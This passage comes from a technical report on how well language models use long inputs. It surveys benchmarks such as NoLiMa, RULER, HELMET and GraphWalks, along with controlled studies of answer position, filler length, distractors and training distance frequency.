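|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 128,000 | 99.3% | 89.2% | 69.7% | 8,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 128,000 | 97.3% | 72.1% | 42.7% | 2,000 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 128,000 | 94.7% | 60.1% | 38.0% | 2,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2 million | 92.6% | 63.9% | 48.2% | 2,000 |
| Command R+ | 128,000 | 90.9% | 39.5% | 7.4% | Under 1,000 |
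| Mistral Large 2 | 128,000 | 87.9% | 51.5% | 18.7% | 2,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 200,000 | 87.6% | 61.7% | 29.8% | 4,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1 million | 84.7% | 44.4% | 28.6% | Under 1,000 |

At 32,000 tokens, ten of the 12 models scored below half their base score. The exceptions were GPT-4o and, narrowly, Gemini 1.5 Pro. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had found 99.7% of the planted sentences in Anthropic's test at 200,000 tokens, but it answered only 29.8% of these questions correctly at 32,000. Gemini 1.5 Pro's effective context length was a thousandth of its published limit.

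That ratio applies only to this test. Llama 3.1 70B also had an effective context length of 2,000 tokens on NoLiMa, but it reached 16,000 on BABILong, another test that hides facts in books, with a similar threshold.

Still, there is good evidence that the wording of the questions caused most of the decline. Modarressi and colleagues kept the needles but changed each question to include its needle's keyword, so the Dresden question asked about the Semper Opera House instead. Llama 3.3 70B then answered 98.5% correctly at 32,000 tokens, compared with 56.2% of the one-step questions and 25.9% of the two-step ones in their original wording.

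In another control, the researchers kept the original questions but offered four characters' names to choose from, one of them correct. Scores at 32,000 tokens rose to 93.1% and 87.2%. Having only four candidates explains some of the rise, but guessing alone would score only 25%.

Performance fell when the text included a distractor, a sentence that contained the question's keyword but had nothing to do with the answer. Adding one reduced GPT-4o's effective context length from 8,000 tokens to 1,000.

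A better prompt helped here too, but much less than it had helped Claude 2.1. When the researchers told Llama 3.3 70B to reason step by step before answering, its score on two-step questions at 32,000 tokens rose from 25.9% to 34.3%, compared with Claude 2.1's rise from 27% to 98%. The failures also had a different pattern from the ones Kamradt found in GPT-4 Turbo. On two-step questions, longer inputs lowered accuracy at every depth, including the beginning and end of the text.

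The words in a request often differ from the words an agent needs to find. A user might ask an agent to cancel a subscription when the link on the page is labeled "End membership", or a bug report might describe customers being logged out when the faulty function has a name like "refresh_token". A good needle score is weak evidence that a model will make such connections in a long input, especially if the user's words also appear in an irrelevant passage.

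### Newer models

Adobe Research added models to its *NoLiMa* results page until July 2025. GPT-4.1, which has a million-token window, scored 79.8% at 32,000 tokens, ten points more than GPT-4o, and 64.7% at 128,000. Its effective context length was 16,000 tokens. Llama 4 Scout, which has an advertised window of 10 million tokens, scored 21.6% at 32,000 and had an effective context length of 1,000.

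The page also has results for reasoning models on the ten hardest items. OpenAI's o1 fell from 99.9% on short inputs to 31.1% at 32,000 tokens, which was worse than GPT-4o's 38.5% on the same items. Its successor o3 reached 58.5%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.6%. The models were improving quickly, but even the best of them lost about two fifths of their accuracy at 32,000 tokens, a small part of their context window. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a study of 18 models, likewise found them less reliable on longer inputs, even in simple tasks.

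Adobe Research lists no scores for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or the Gemini 4 models. The 2024 figures are a poor guide to what these models can do, given how much o3 improved on o1.

Researchers were still using NoLiMa in late 2026, often on small models that anyone can download. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B, an Alibaba model from 2024, scored 36.7% at 4,000 tokens and 17.2% at 32,000. The newer but smaller Qwen3-4B fell from 30.6% to 4.0%. The paper's method, which uses the question to adjust how the model represents token positions, raised Qwen2.5-7B's scores to 56.5% and 29.1%, but the score still fell by about half between the two lengths.

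*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) extends the test to 1 million characters, or roughly 250,000 tokens. It also requires the model to cite the needle as well as answer the question, so guessing the right name no longer earns full credit. Some versions add a second needle that contradicts common knowledge, so a model that answers from its training instead of the text is likely to be wrong.

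## RULER: measuring how much of the window works

In the plain needle test, a model has to find one fact. RULER, a benchmark that Nvidia researchers first released in April 2024, tests whether models can find several facts at once, follow chains of references and count words, with each task repeated at lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. In *RULER*, Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested 17 models with published limits of 32,000 tokens or more. The models did almost perfectly on the plain needle test, but 16 of them fell below RULER's pass mark before they reached their published limits. The researchers tested the exception, Gemini 1.5 Pro, on only about an eighth of its window.

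### Thirteen tasks in four groups

A program generates every RULER input, so a tester can set its length and difficulty.

Eight of RULER's 13 tasks are needle tests. The needles are sentences such as "One of the special magic numbers for long-context is: 12345". In a multi-key task, the text also contains distractors, such as a sentence that gives the number 54321 for "large-model", and the question asks only for the long-context number. The easiest multi-key task hides three distractors among Paul Graham's essays. In the two harder ones, distractors fill the entire text, and in the hardest the model has to match one 32-digit identifier to another. Two more needle tasks ask for four numbers at once.

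One task is variable tracking. The text states that X1 = 12345, later that X2 = X1, and later that X3 = X2. The model has to list every variable with the value 12345. The benchmark uses a chain of five variables, with filler between the statements. Hsieh and colleagues designed the task as a simple stand-in for tracking a person whom a story refers to in different ways.

Two tasks involve counting words. In one, the model has to name the ten most common words in a list that may run to 128,000 tokens. Each of the ten appears 30 times and every other word three times. In the other, the model has to name the three most frequent words in a coded text where a word's frequency falls steeply with its rank. No sentence in either input states the answer, so searching for one doesn't help.

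The last two tasks involve answering questions. Hsieh and colleagues took questions from two collections, SQuAD and HotpotQA, and hid the paragraphs containing the answer among other paragraphs from the same collection. A question about when a university opened might come with one paragraph on its history and hundreds on unrelated subjects. HotpotQA's questions require combining facts from more than one paragraph.

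### Scoring and the pass mark

The 17 models were Gemini 1.5 Pro, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, and 15 models with downloadable weights. None of them was a Claude model, so RULER has no effective length to compare with Anthropic's 200,000-token limit.

Each model answered 500 examples of each of the 13 tasks at six lengths, for a total of 39,000 answers. Its score at a given length is its average over the tasks. Each reply is scored by how much of the expected answer it contains, so leaving out one of five variables lowers the score but adding a wrong one does not.

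RULER ended each prompt with the opening words of the answer, much like the sentence Anthropic added for Claude 2.1. This kept models from refusing to answer or explaining themselves first. RULER's 2024 scores therefore measure how well models answer without first writing out any reasoning.

RULER defines a model's effective context length as the longest tested input at which it scores above 85.6%. Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model from 2023, got that score on inputs of 4,000 tokens, the most it could take. So a model passes at 64,000 tokens if it scores higher there than a weak model does on a few pages.

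### Results

The table shows seven of the 17 models, plus Mistral Large 2, which was added to *RULER*'s results page after the paper was published.

| Model | Published limit | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | Effective context length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 million | 96.7% | 95.9% | 95.9% | 94.4% | At least 128,000 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 128,000 | 96.6% | 93.2% | 87.0% | 81.2% | 64,000 |
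| Llama 3.1 70B | 128,000 | 96.5% | 94.8% | 88.4% | 66.6% | 64,000 |
| Command R+ | 128,000 | 95.6% | 92.0% | 84.3% | 63.1% | 32,000 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 128,000 | 96.2% | 93.0% | 78.8% | 23.7% | 32,000 |
| GLM-4 9B | 1 million | 94.7% | 89.9% | 86.7% | 83.1% | 64,000 |
| Llama 3 70B, extended by Gradient AI | 1 million | 95.1% | 85.4% | 80.9% | 72.1% | 16,000 |
| LWM 7B | 1 million | 82.3% | 69.1% | 68.1% | 65.0% | Under 4,000 |

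Most of these models scored almost the same at 4,000 tokens, because Hsieh and colleagues picked tasks that models could do at that length. At 128,000 tokens, their scores differed by up to 70 points. GPT-4 Turbo's effective length was half its published limit, while Gemini 1.5 Pro lost only 2.3 points over the whole range. Ten of the 17 models in the paper passed at 32,000 tokens, a length that all of them were supposed to handle.

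Gradient AI's extended version of Llama 3 70B had a published limit of 1 million tokens but an effective length of only 16,000. Meta's own Llama 3.1 70B had a much smaller window but an effective length four times as long. Training on longer inputs did not guarantee better results. Alibaba trained Qwen2 72B on inputs of 32,000 tokens and extended its window to 128,000 afterwards, yet it did better than Gradient AI's model at every length up to 32,000.

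RULER's score is an average over 13 tasks, eight of which are needle tests, so it can hide poor results on the other five. GPT-4 Turbo's 81.2% at 128,000 tokens could come from perfect needle scores and an average of only 51% on the rest.

To see how models went wrong, Hsieh and colleagues examined Yi-34B, a Chinese model with a 200,000-token window, on inputs of up to 256,000 tokens. When distractors filled the whole text, its accuracy at 256,000 tokens fell by about 40 points, and it often returned a number that appeared near the right one in the input. In the ten-word counting task at 128,000 tokens, more than 80% of its output was copied from the worked example at the start of the prompt. On the question-answering tasks, it ended up scoring little better than it did with no documents. A small Mistral model sometimes gave "the", "an" and "a" as the most common words without counting.

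These errors are hard for an agent to catch because the replies look normal. A harness can detect a refusal or a truncated reply, but a wrong number copied from the neighbouring sentence would pass a format check.

### How the pass mark sets the answer

How much of GPT-4 Turbo's 128,000-token window works depends on the pass mark. The model scored 93.2% at 32,000 tokens, 87.0% at 64,000 and 81.2% at 128,000. With a pass mark of 85.6%, its effective length is 64,000 tokens, half the window. A mark of 90% would reduce that to 32,000, a quarter of the window, and a mark of 80% would raise it to the full 128,000.

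The next table applies these three marks to other models. The mark in the last column is 85% of each model's own score at 4,000 tokens. This follows NoLiMa, the needle test without shared words, which also compares each model with its own short-text score.

| Model | Mark of 90% | Mark of 85.6% | Mark of 80% | 85% of own score at 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 64,000 |
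| Llama 3.1 70B | 32,000 | 64,000 | 64,000 | 64,000 |
| Command R+ | 32,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 64,000 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32,000 | 32,000 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| GLM-4 9B | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 128,000 |
| Llama 3 70B, extended by Gradient AI | 16,000 | 16,000 | 64,000 | 64,000 |
| LWM 7B | Under 4,000 | Under 4,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |

Mistral Large 2 has the same effective length at every pass mark because its score drops steeply after 32,000 tokens. GLM-4's score declines gradually, so its effective length varies eightfold depending on the pass mark. LWM never reaches 85.6%, even on short texts, but it loses a smaller share of its score than Llama 3.1 70B does. LWM can therefore look bad at long inputs or just bad at the tasks, depending on which of the last three columns one reads.

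Small differences in score can also greatly change a model's effective length. InternLM2.5, another model with a published limit of 1 million tokens, scored 85.5% at 8,000 tokens, a tenth of a point below the mark, so its effective length is 4,000. With a mark of 82%, it would be 32,000. At 64,000 tokens, the November 2024 version of Mistral Large scored 85.9% and the August version of Command R+ scored 85.4%, so Mistral Large has an effective length of 64,000 and Command R+ has one of 32,000. An average of about 85% over 6,500 examples has a standard error of up to 0.4 points, so chance could easily explain the difference between their scores.

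The results page doesn't apply the mark consistently. It lists Qwen3-14B as effective beyond 128,000 tokens with a score of 85.1% at that length, and Qwen3-4B as effective at 64,000 with 77.8%. Alibaba supplied both sets of scores. Readers are better off using the scores and ignoring the column of effective lengths.

The choice of test affects a model's effective context length even more than the choice of threshold. Gemini 1.5 Pro had an effective length of 2,000 tokens on NoLiMa and at least 128,000 on RULER, which is at least 64 times as long, although the thresholds were broadly similar. An effective context length is therefore meaningful only when the test and threshold are given.

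The 85.6% threshold is also too lenient for many agents, because errors add up when a task depends on several facts. If a task depends on ten independent facts, an agent with that accuracy would get all ten right only about 21% of the time. If an agent can check its work and try again, its builder could accept a lower threshold and use more of the window.

### Objections to RULER

Finding magic numbers is not useful in itself, and a model that can do it may not read contracts well. Hsieh and colleagues describe variable tracking and word counting as stand-ins for real tasks, but concede that they could not verify that the stand-ins work. They write that researchers should prefer more realistic tests where these exist.

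Yen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested 59 models on HELMET, a benchmark with seven categories of task, including summarization, question answering over long documents, and answering with citations. They concluded that synthetic tasks such as the needle test don't reliably predict how well a model does in the other categories. Scores in the different categories were also only weakly related to one another, so no single number is likely to replace RULER's. For developers who need a quick test, they recommend questions that a model must answer from a large set of retrieved passages, because scores on these questions better predicted scores in the other categories.

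However, three of the four tasks in HELMET's own synthetic category come from RULER. Yen and colleagues chose them because they tracked performance on realistic tasks. Two of the three are multi-key tasks with many distractors. The objection therefore applies more to the easy needle tasks in RULER's average than to the hard ones.

HELMET also criticizes RULER for ranking models in an unexpected order. When Yen and colleagues ran RULER on six leading models at 128,000 tokens, Gemini 1.5 Flash beat the larger and generally stronger Gemini 1.5 Pro. Hsieh and colleagues reported a similar result at the same length, where Llama 3.1 8B scored 77.0% and the 70B model from the same family scored 66.6%. Yen and colleagues treat such results as a sign that the benchmark is unreliable. That is only partly convincing, since a smaller model may really be better at a particular length, and a test that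 always confirmed expectations would have little use. RULER's weak link to realistic tasks is better evidence against it.

RULER also differs from real reading in what the extra length contains. In most RULER tasks it is irrelevant text, which can only make the task harder. In HELMET's summarization tasks, a longer input includes more of the document. On one of its two sets of documents, GPT-4o's score rose from 13.6 with 8,000 tokens to 32.9 with 128,000, because the shorter inputs left out most of what the summary had to cover. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 14.1 to 31.2 at 32,000 tokens, then fell slightly to 29.2 at 128,000. An agent builder who cut inputs to a model's effective length on RULER could therefore hurt performance more by removing text than the extra length would have.

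RULER also gives one score for each length and doesn't report where in the text the needed information was, so a builder can't use it to decide whether to put instructions before or after a long document. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also say they did little testing of whether prompt wording changes the scores, and they warn that high scores at 4,000 tokens don't prove mastery of short texts, because harder versions of the tasks lowered scores at short lengths too.

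### Tests since 2024

Open models have since caught up on the original benchmark. Qwen3-235B, an Alibaba model from 2025, scored 90.6% at 128,000 tokens, about nine points more than GPT-4 Turbo. AI21's Jamba 1.5 Large scored 95.1%. Both developers reported their own models' scores.

*RULERv2* (2025) redesigns the benchmark so that testers can see whether a model failed to find information or failed to use it. It covers multi-key needles, multi-value needles and questions over several documents. Each type of task starts with basic retrieval and gets harder in steps until the model has to solve a problem with what it found. All 31 models in the study, seven closed and 24 with open weights, got worse as inputs grew, including those with million-token windows. Models did better when the prompt told them to retrieve the relevant passages before solving the problem. Models that reasoned step by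 step did this without being told, which suggests that RULER's ban on explanations made the 2024 models score lower than they could have.

*LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses real documents, with 1,500 questions on English and Chinese texts of 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Five leading models drafted the questions and answers, and human experts checked them. All five ranked among the top six of the 46 models tested. They may be the strongest models, but each may also have had an advantage on the questions it drafted.

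MiniMax-Text-01, which has a published limit of 4 million tokens, scored 45.00 out of 100. Chen and colleagues write that this is behind most models with windows of 128,000 tokens, but their results put it behind only nine of the 25. One of the nine was GPT-4o, which scored 49.44 even though the testers had to cut the longest documents roughly in half to fit its window. The low score shows that MiniMax-Text-01 makes poor use of texts up to 256,000 tokens, but the benchmark stops there, at about a sixteenth of the published limit, so it doesn't measure how much of the full window works.

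Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall score, 73.42. It scored 74.50 on texts of 8,000 tokens and 71.77 on texts of 256,000, a difference that could be chance with 250 questions at each length. Chen and colleagues conclude that, within this range, longer texts are no longer much harder for the best models. Models still scored 7 to 11 points lower when they had to combine evidence from across a whole document than when the answer was in one part of it. Reasoning before answering also made a large difference, raising Claude Sonnet 4's score from 56.07 to 69.87.

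### Long-context scores in the 2026 model cards

AI companies now publish results at 256,000 and 1 million tokens in their model cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. One common test is GraphWalks, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-4.1. It fills the context with a list of links between nodes named with random codes. In the "parents" task, the model has to find every node that links to a given one. In the search task, it has to find every node exactly a given number of steps from a starting node, so each lookup depends on the one before. The F1 score penalises both missing and wrong nodes.

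The figures below come from Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026).

| Model | Search, 256,000 tokens | Search, 1 million | Parents, 256,000 | Parents, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.1% | 16.3% | 95.4% | 48.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.9% | 40.3% | 93.6% | 56.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9% | 68.1% | 99.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1% | 79.4% | 99.96% | 97.5% |
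| GPT-5.5 | 73.7% | 45.4% | 90.1% | 58.5% |

Opus 4.8 came out six weeks after Opus 4.7 and scored 28 points higher on the search task at 1 million tokens. The current leaders, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, are newer than every model in the table and probably do better. But every model in the table scored lower on both tasks at 1 million tokens than at 256,000.

The companies' scores are only roughly comparable, because GPT-5.5's come from OpenAI, while Anthropic corrected an ambiguity in the scoring and reworded the search prompt for its own models. Customers can't repeat Anthropic's tests at 1 million tokens because the problems are slightly longer than its public service accepts.

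The choice of test can reverse the ranking of two models. Opus 4.7 beat Opus 4.6 by 24 points on the search task at 1 million tokens, but All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* reports that Opus 4.7 was worse than its predecessor at finding several needles in a long context.

Google's multi-needle scores at 128,000 and 1 million tokens are also not directly comparable. They come from a test called MRCR, which hides several similar requests in a long conversation and asks for the reply to one of them. In Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, the score for 128,000 tokens is cumulative, so it covers shorter inputs too, while the score for 1 million is for that length alone. Subtracting one from the other exaggerates the decline, because a cumulative score can be much higher than the score at the longest length it covers. In RULER, for example, GPT-4 Turbo averaged 91.6% over all lengths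 up to 128,000 tokens but scored 81.2% at 128,000.

Applying RULER's 85.6% threshold to the graph tasks gives Claude Mythos 5 an effective length of 256,000 tokens on the search task and about 1 million on the parents task. At 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 falls below the threshold on the search task but meets it on the parents task. An agent that follows function calls through a repository does something closer to the search task.

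## Why accuracy falls as the input grows: four controlled experiments

Lengthening a RULER input changes several things at once. The answer may sit deeper in the text, there is more to read, more passages resemble the answer, and the model has to connect tokens that are farther apart. Testers can't tell from a lower score which of these caused the drop. Researchers have tried to separate them by changing one and holding the others as steady as they could. The cause matters to agent builders because the remedies differ. Reordering the text won't help much if the problem is its length, and shortening it won't help if the remaining text contradicts itself.

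### Position: moving the answer through the text

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer. The 2,655 questions came from Google searches. A search system picked the other passages, called distractors, by choosing those most relevant to the question that did not contain the answer. The researchers then varied only the position of the passage with the answer. With 20 passages, the input was about 3,000 tokens long.

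| Model | Answer in 1st passage | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | No passages | Only the right passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% | 56.1% | 88.3% |
| LongChat 13B | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% | 35.0% | 83.4% |
| Claude 1.3 | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% | 48.3% | 76.1% |
| MPT-30B | 53.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 56.3% | 31.5% | 81.9% |

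GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell 22 points when the answer moved from the first passage to the tenth. That was slightly worse than when it answered from memory, with no passages. The inputs had the same length and text, so neither can explain the loss.

The U-shaped curve became the paper's best-known result, but it was much deeper for GPT-3.5 Turbo than for the other models. Claude 1.3's scores varied by only about 4 points, and LongChat's barely rose when the answer was at the end of the input. Position explains only part of the drop in accuracy. Even with the answer in the best position, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 12.5 points lower than when given only the passage containing the answer.

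Two controls rule out simpler explanations. Models might have learned to trust the top search results, so the researchers shuffled the distractors and told the models that the order was random. The curve kept its shape. Replacing the distractors with random Wikipedia passages raised every model's score but also left the shape of the curve unchanged.

The 16,000-token version of GPT-3.5 Turbo gave almost the same results as the 4,000-token version on inputs that fit both, so the larger window did not help. When the input grew from 10 passages to 30, the larger version's accuracy fell by 3.5 points if the answer came first and by about 10 points if it was in the middle, where accuracy was already lower.

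A simple fix, putting the request both before and after the data, worked on an easier task but made little difference with the Wikipedia passages. The easier task was to look up one of 300 random identifiers. The 16,000-token model scored as low as 45.6% when the identifier was in the worst position, but 100% when the request was repeated. A model reads from left to right, so without the first copy it processes all the data before it reaches the request.

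### Whether newer models still show the pattern

Some models still do worst with facts in the middle of the input, but the middle is no longer reliably the worst place. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) found the U-shaped curve in three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, and found that artificially raising the model's attention to the middle passages could flatten it. Chroma put its needles at 11 positions and saw no notable differences between positions in the 18 models it tested. On inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, Yen and colleagues found that models generally did best with facts near the end, and often did better with facts in the middle than at the start.

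How much accuracy drops in the middle of the input seems to depend largely on the surrounding text. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) compared nine recent models on material in the middle and at the end of the input. With one kind of filler, labelled "questions only", all five models in the first round scored 22 to 94 points lower in the middle than at the end at 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. The drop persisted in four newer models. With another kind of filler, which included solutions, three of those four scored within 6 points of their end-of-input score at 64,000 tokens. Testing only with the second filler would have made the problem look nearly solved.

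The effect may also be weaker for standing instructions than for facts. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) placed rules at five positions in the files that tell coding agents how to behave and found no detectable U-shape, though it could have missed a small one. All of these tests predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Length: adding text that contains nothing

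Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to remove every difficulty except length. They took short problems, put the facts at the start and the question at the end, and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of filler in between. The four tasks were adding three of 50 listed numbers, solving school maths problems, answering multiple-choice questions, and writing short Python functions. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the facts and the question word for word, and counted any deviation as a failure.

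Llama 3.1 8B recited 97% of the multiple-choice problems perfectly, both without filler and with 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays as filler. But its accuracy on the same problems fell from 63.2% without the filler to 39.0% with it.

The researchers then replaced the essays with blank space. Next they moved the blank space to the front, so that the facts came directly before the question. Finally they prevented the model from attending to any of the filler but still counted it in the position numbers, which left the facts 30,000 positions away from the question. The table shows how many points Llama 3.1 8B lost in each case with 30,000 tokens of filler.

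| Task | Score without filler | Essays | Blank space | Blank space, facts beside the question | Hidden filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers | 96–97% | 85 | 48 | 20 | 50 |
| School maths | 86–88% | 12 | 7 | 7 | 20 |
| Multiple choice | 63% | 24 | 20 | 19 | 21 |
| Python functions | 57% | 48 | 32 | 18 | 50 |

Essays lowered accuracy more than blank space did on every task, so the content of the added text matters. But accuracy also fell when there was no distracting text and the facts were in the best possible place, so position can't be the only cause.

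"Perfect retrieval" is a little too strong. A model that can recite the facts on request may still fail to use them when solving the problem. The multiple-choice prompt called for only the number of the right option, so the model could not write the facts out first. Recitation also wasn't always perfect, and on the adding task its accuracy fell by 17 points at 30,000 tokens of essays.

The evidence is weaker for commercial models, which the researchers tested only with blank space between the facts and the question. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school maths, 3 on Python, 1 on multiple choice and none on the adding task. Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on school maths. A Claude model fell 67.6 points on multiple choice to 14.6%, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, so it was probably failing to answer in the required form. The paper also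 prints identical figures for Claude on two tasks, which makes those results hard to trust. Length alone clearly hurt Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, the two small open models in the study, but it hurt GPT-4o and Gemini much less.

Du and colleagues propose asking the model to copy out the relevant facts, then giving it those facts and the question in a new, short prompt. With about 26,000 tokens of essays in the input, this raised Mistral 7B's score on school maths from 35.5% to 66.7%. It also raised GPT-4o's scores on RULER's question-answering tasks by up to 4 points. The method requires an extra call, and it fails if the model can't find the facts.

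### Competing text: distractors and contradictions

In ordinary documents, longer text also contains more passages that resemble the answer. Chroma tested the effect of such passages by planting distractors. One question asked for the best writing advice the author had received from a college classmate, and the needle gave the answer, which was to write every week. The distractors closely resembled the needle, but a careful reader could reject all of them. In one, the advice came from a college professor, and in another, it was the worst advice from the classmate.

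A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop grew with input length. Some distractors lowered accuracy much more than others. Claude models tended to say they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer.

Chroma also ran a more realistic test that asked models questions about a long chat history. Models did much better when given only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens, than when given the full history of about 113,000 tokens. In the needle tests, all 18 models found needles more easily when the filler's sentences were shuffled into random order, which is harder to explain. Chroma sells software for retrieving documents, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long prompts work badly, but it published its code for others to check.

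These experiments don't show how competing text causes errors. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Yinuo Liu, 2026; not the Liu of the position study) examined attention to find out. Each text contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended with a request for the river's code. In one version, the statement was surrounded by neutral filler, which was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. In the other, the filler was more statements of the same form, with codes for various things. Both versions were the same length and had the river statement in the same place.

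With neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered at least 96% correctly at every length from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. With competing statements, it answered 11% to 21%. Attention offers a reason. If s is a token's attention score, the share of attention that goes to the evidence is

**share = e^s(evidence) / (e^s(evidence) + the sum of e^s over all other tokens)**

Suppose the evidence contributes 100 to this total and 1,000 unrelated tokens contribute 0.01 each. The evidence then gets 100/110, or 91%, of the attention. Adding one competing near-copy of the evidence that also contributes 100 lowers that share to 100/210, or 48%, a much larger drop than the 1,000 unrelated tokens caused.

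Yinuo Liu measured this share of attention in over 126,000 trials on five models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. In inputs of 512 to 2,048 tokens, the logarithm of the share explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much probability the right answer lost, while the logarithm of the input length explained 2% to 8%. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the drop in probability stayed near zero until the share fell to about 35%, then grew steeply. Nobody changed the attention directly to see whether the answers improved, so the results show that attention predicts the errors but not that it causes them.

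A larger weakness of the experiment is that the prompt contained no rule for choosing between statements that gave the same river different codes, so even a perfect reader would have to guess. These rival statements caused nearly all the damage. With one rival, a fair guess would halve the probability of the right code, but Qwen2.5-1.5B's fell to about a quarter. With five rivals, a fair guess would cut it to a sixth, but the model's fell to about a twenty-fifth. So part of the loss was unavoidable and part was a real failure. At 32,000 tokens, an average text contained about 50 rivals and a fair guess would be right only 2% of the time, so low accuracy at that length is weak evidence about the model's ability to read.

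Statements about other things, such as the code of a mountain, did little harm in short texts. The study doesn't measure their effect separately at 4,096 tokens or more, because every text of that length also contained a contradiction. Chroma's distractors are better evidence that text which only resembles the answer can mislead a model. The attention study is more relevant to an agent whose history contains two versions of the same file. The harness can prevent that contradiction by deleting the old version or marking it as out of date.

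### Where the two results disagree

Du and colleagues conclude that input length alone lowers accuracy. Yinuo Liu concludes that length barely lowers accuracy when a model only has to retrieve a fact, and that the hidden-filler experiment did not measure the effect of length.

Both got the same result when they hid the filler. Yinuo Liu repeated that test on two other models, which lost 11 to 18 points on multiple choice at 30,000 hidden tokens. But hiding the filler also hurt simple retrieval. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered about half of the secret-code questions with the filler hidden and nearly all with the same filler visible. If the extra length were the cause, the visible filler should have done at least as much harm. The paper's explanation is that hiding the filler leaves a long gap in the position numbers, which did not occur in the model's training.

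Blank space isn't a neutral substitute for text either. On multiple-choice questions at 4,096 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell from 59.1% to 36.0% with blank space but only to 57.5% with neutral filler. This also weakens the length study's other experiments, including the one with the facts right next to the question.

Differences between the tasks can explain much of the remaining disagreement. The secret-code test requires the model to copy one number, while the problems in the length study require it to calculate, choose an answer or write code. Yinuo Liu accepts that length may still hurt reasoning. In *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) found a similar difference in GPT-4.1. When they increased the input from 256 to 2,048 tokens, accuracy fell from 63.5% to 57.0% on questions with the answer in a single passage, and from 57.5% to 30.5%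 on questions that combine facts from several passages. But their filler came from other questions in the same collections, so it may have competed with the evidence. They also kept only 256 tokens around the answer, which may have cut off a second fact that some questions needed.

The essays in the length study are therefore important evidence of a real effect on reasoning, at least in small models. They were ordinary visible text unrelated to the problems, yet adding them lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 12 to 85 points. A direct test would add at least 30,000 tokens of neutral text to reasoning problems and compare several kinds of text. Yinuo Liu did this with multiple-choice questions, but only up to 4,096 tokens.

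### Training: long distances are rare

A model may also handle long inputs badly because it had little training on them. *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traced the shortfall to how often each distance between two tokens occurs in training.

Most open models represent position by distance: when one token attends to another, the calculation depends on how many tokens apart they are. The model has to learn how to use each distance from examples. In a training text of L tokens, the number of pairs that are i tokens apart is

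**f(i) = L − i**

A text of 2,048 tokens contains 2,047 pairs of neighbouring tokens but only one pair that is 2,047 tokens apart. Pairs separated by at least half the text's length make up about a quarter of all pairs, and those separated by at least three quarters make up about a sixteenth. Short documents reduce these shares further, because a 500-token document has no pairs more than 499 tokens apart. When the researchers cut SlimPajama, a public collection of training text, into pieces of at most 2,048 tokens, pairs more than 1,024 tokens apart made up less than 20% of the total, and those more than 1,536 apart made up less than 5%.

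An and colleagues trained two models of 1.3 billion parameters from scratch on the same data, one with texts of up to 2,048 tokens and the other with texts of up to 4,096. At regular intervals during training, they hid four numbers in a text and measured the longest input at which the model could still find two of them. The model trained on longer texts reached 1,400 tokens after 400 billion tokens of training, while the other needed about 1 trillion. But by the time each model could handle 1,280 tokens, that distance had occurred about 100 billion times in its training. How often a distance occurred in training predicted success better than the length of the training window did.

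This also fits the results for larger models. Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, with training windows of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, scored at least 98% on the four-number test at full length. Llama 3.1 8B, whose developers extended its window to 128,000 tokens with further training, scored 66%.

The proposed remedy, called STRING, replaces rare distances with common ones while the model is running. It needs no new training. In a text of nine tokens, the distances from the last token back to each of the nine are 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. STRING changes them in three steps:

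1. It discards the rarest distances, here 8, 7 and 6.
2. It shifts the remaining ones to cover the gap, giving 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0. The last three tokens keep their true distances, and the others now seem three tokens closer.
3. It adds a small constant to the shifted distances, so that a faraway token can't seem as close as a neighbour.

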